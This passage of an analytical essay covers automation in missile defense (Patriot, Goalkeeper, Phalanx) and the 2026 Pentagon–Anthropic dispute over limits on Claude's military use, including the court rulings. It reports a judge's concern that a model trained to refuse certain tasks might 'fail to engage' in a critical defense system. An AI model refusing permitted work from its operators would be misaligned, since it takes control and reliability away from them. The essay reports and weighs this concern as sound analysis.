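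When engineers reuse software in a new system, they can bring along an automatic mode without anyone reconsidering whether it suits the new setting. An engineer told Hawley that this happened when Patriot took its logic from Safeguard. The claim rests on one person's recollection, though Patriot's later trouble with aircraft is consistent with it.

An upgrade can also change how a weapon makes decisions without changing its role. New algorithms helped the Dutch Goalkeeper gun detect targets sooner and switch between them faster. None of the five measures would capture this change, even though faster switching gives an operator less time to step in.

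Small crews could make automation hard to reverse. If a base has cut its crew from 12 people to two and the automatic system proves unreliable, switching it off would leave two people to do the work of 12, and training replacements may take months. Militaries do face pressure to cut staff. Bode reports that Japan and Britain see AI as one way to cope with recruitment problems, and the US Army hopes to run its missile defenses with fewer soldiers.

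There is no documented case of a unit that wanted to return to manual control but lacked the people to do it. Patriot partly supports the idea that automation is hard to reverse, because restricting its automatic fire effectively took it out of combat. But this was because ballistic missiles were too fast for manual control, and a larger crew wouldn't have helped.

A rival can push a country toward automation by fielding a weapon that leaves crews too little time to respond, as the anti-ship missile did. The history of the Phalanx documents this well. Countries might also automate because they fear that a rival will do so first, but this is harder to show. France's Crotale, the Soviet AK-630M and the American Phalanx entered service in 1978, 1979 and 1980. Because weapons take years to develop, these dates suggest that the countries were responding to a shared problem more than to one another's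 automation.

Fear of a rival appears in current arguments for more autonomy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wants more autonomy for drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with countries like China, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. The report describes China as a rival that "could do the same". That possibility can influence American planners, but it isn't evidence that China has removed people from its own defenses.

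### Missile defense in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Missile defense can also be used to argue for lifting limits on other weapons. In 2026 it became a test case in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for that work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

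The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be.

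In early December, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Would the company refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of his answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called that "patently false" and said every version of the contract the company had proposed would let Claude "support missile defense and similar uses".

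Michael later gave his own version in an interview with Pirate Wires, describing Golden Dome weapons in orbit that would have 90 seconds to see, target and shoot a missile. He said it isn't practical to station people in space to do that, so the system needs automation, and AI might pick out decoys and choose the weapon. He added that Anthropic was amenable to this.

Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic would accept missile defense, but they disagreed about the general rule. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael has argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how it uses the technology, according to a person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

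Anthropic wanted to keep the general limit and make exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objects that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for them and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He also writes that the Pentagon didn't accept an offer of joint research to improve reliability. The statement doesn't mention missile defense.

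The Pentagon's practical objection has some merit, because an officer can't negotiate a new exception with a supplier during an attack, and nobody can list every emergency beforehand. But Michael's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. An officer on the ground can approve a shot by an interceptor in orbit, so the constraint is how much time the officer has. If the 90 seconds refer to a ballistic missile's boost phase, the 1987 law appears to require a human decision, and fully automatic fire might not be a "lawful use". The example also involves a weapon that fires at missiles in space, so it is weak evidence about whether an armed drone should choose targets among people.

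Anthropic's exception also has a weakness, because the company would have to explain why a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons in general is reliable enough to help with missile defense. One possible answer for ballistic missiles is that few harmless objects follow the same path. That answer is less convincing for drones and cruise missiles, which share the sky with aircraft. The words "similar uses" also don't make clear where the exception would end.

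Missile defense was clearly an argument in the dispute, and Michael himself traces the conflict to a debate over Golden Dome, but its effect on policy is doubtful. The Pentagon had already asked for "all lawful uses" in the fall, before the reported exchange in December. On January 9, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms, even those unrelated to missiles. The missile defense example probably made an existing demand more persuasive.

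Those contract terms move the limit from the supplier's contract to the law and the Pentagon's own policy, which the president has ordered revised. They don't authorize any particular weapon. Michael has said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Such procedures could keep missile defense separate from riskier uses if they define the risks narrowly enough.

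The negotiations collapsed in late February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shuts it out of defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. It also found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

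On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its limits by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company may have trained a model to refuse certain tasks even if it has no access to the model once the Pentagon is running it.

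Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and didn't intend it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).
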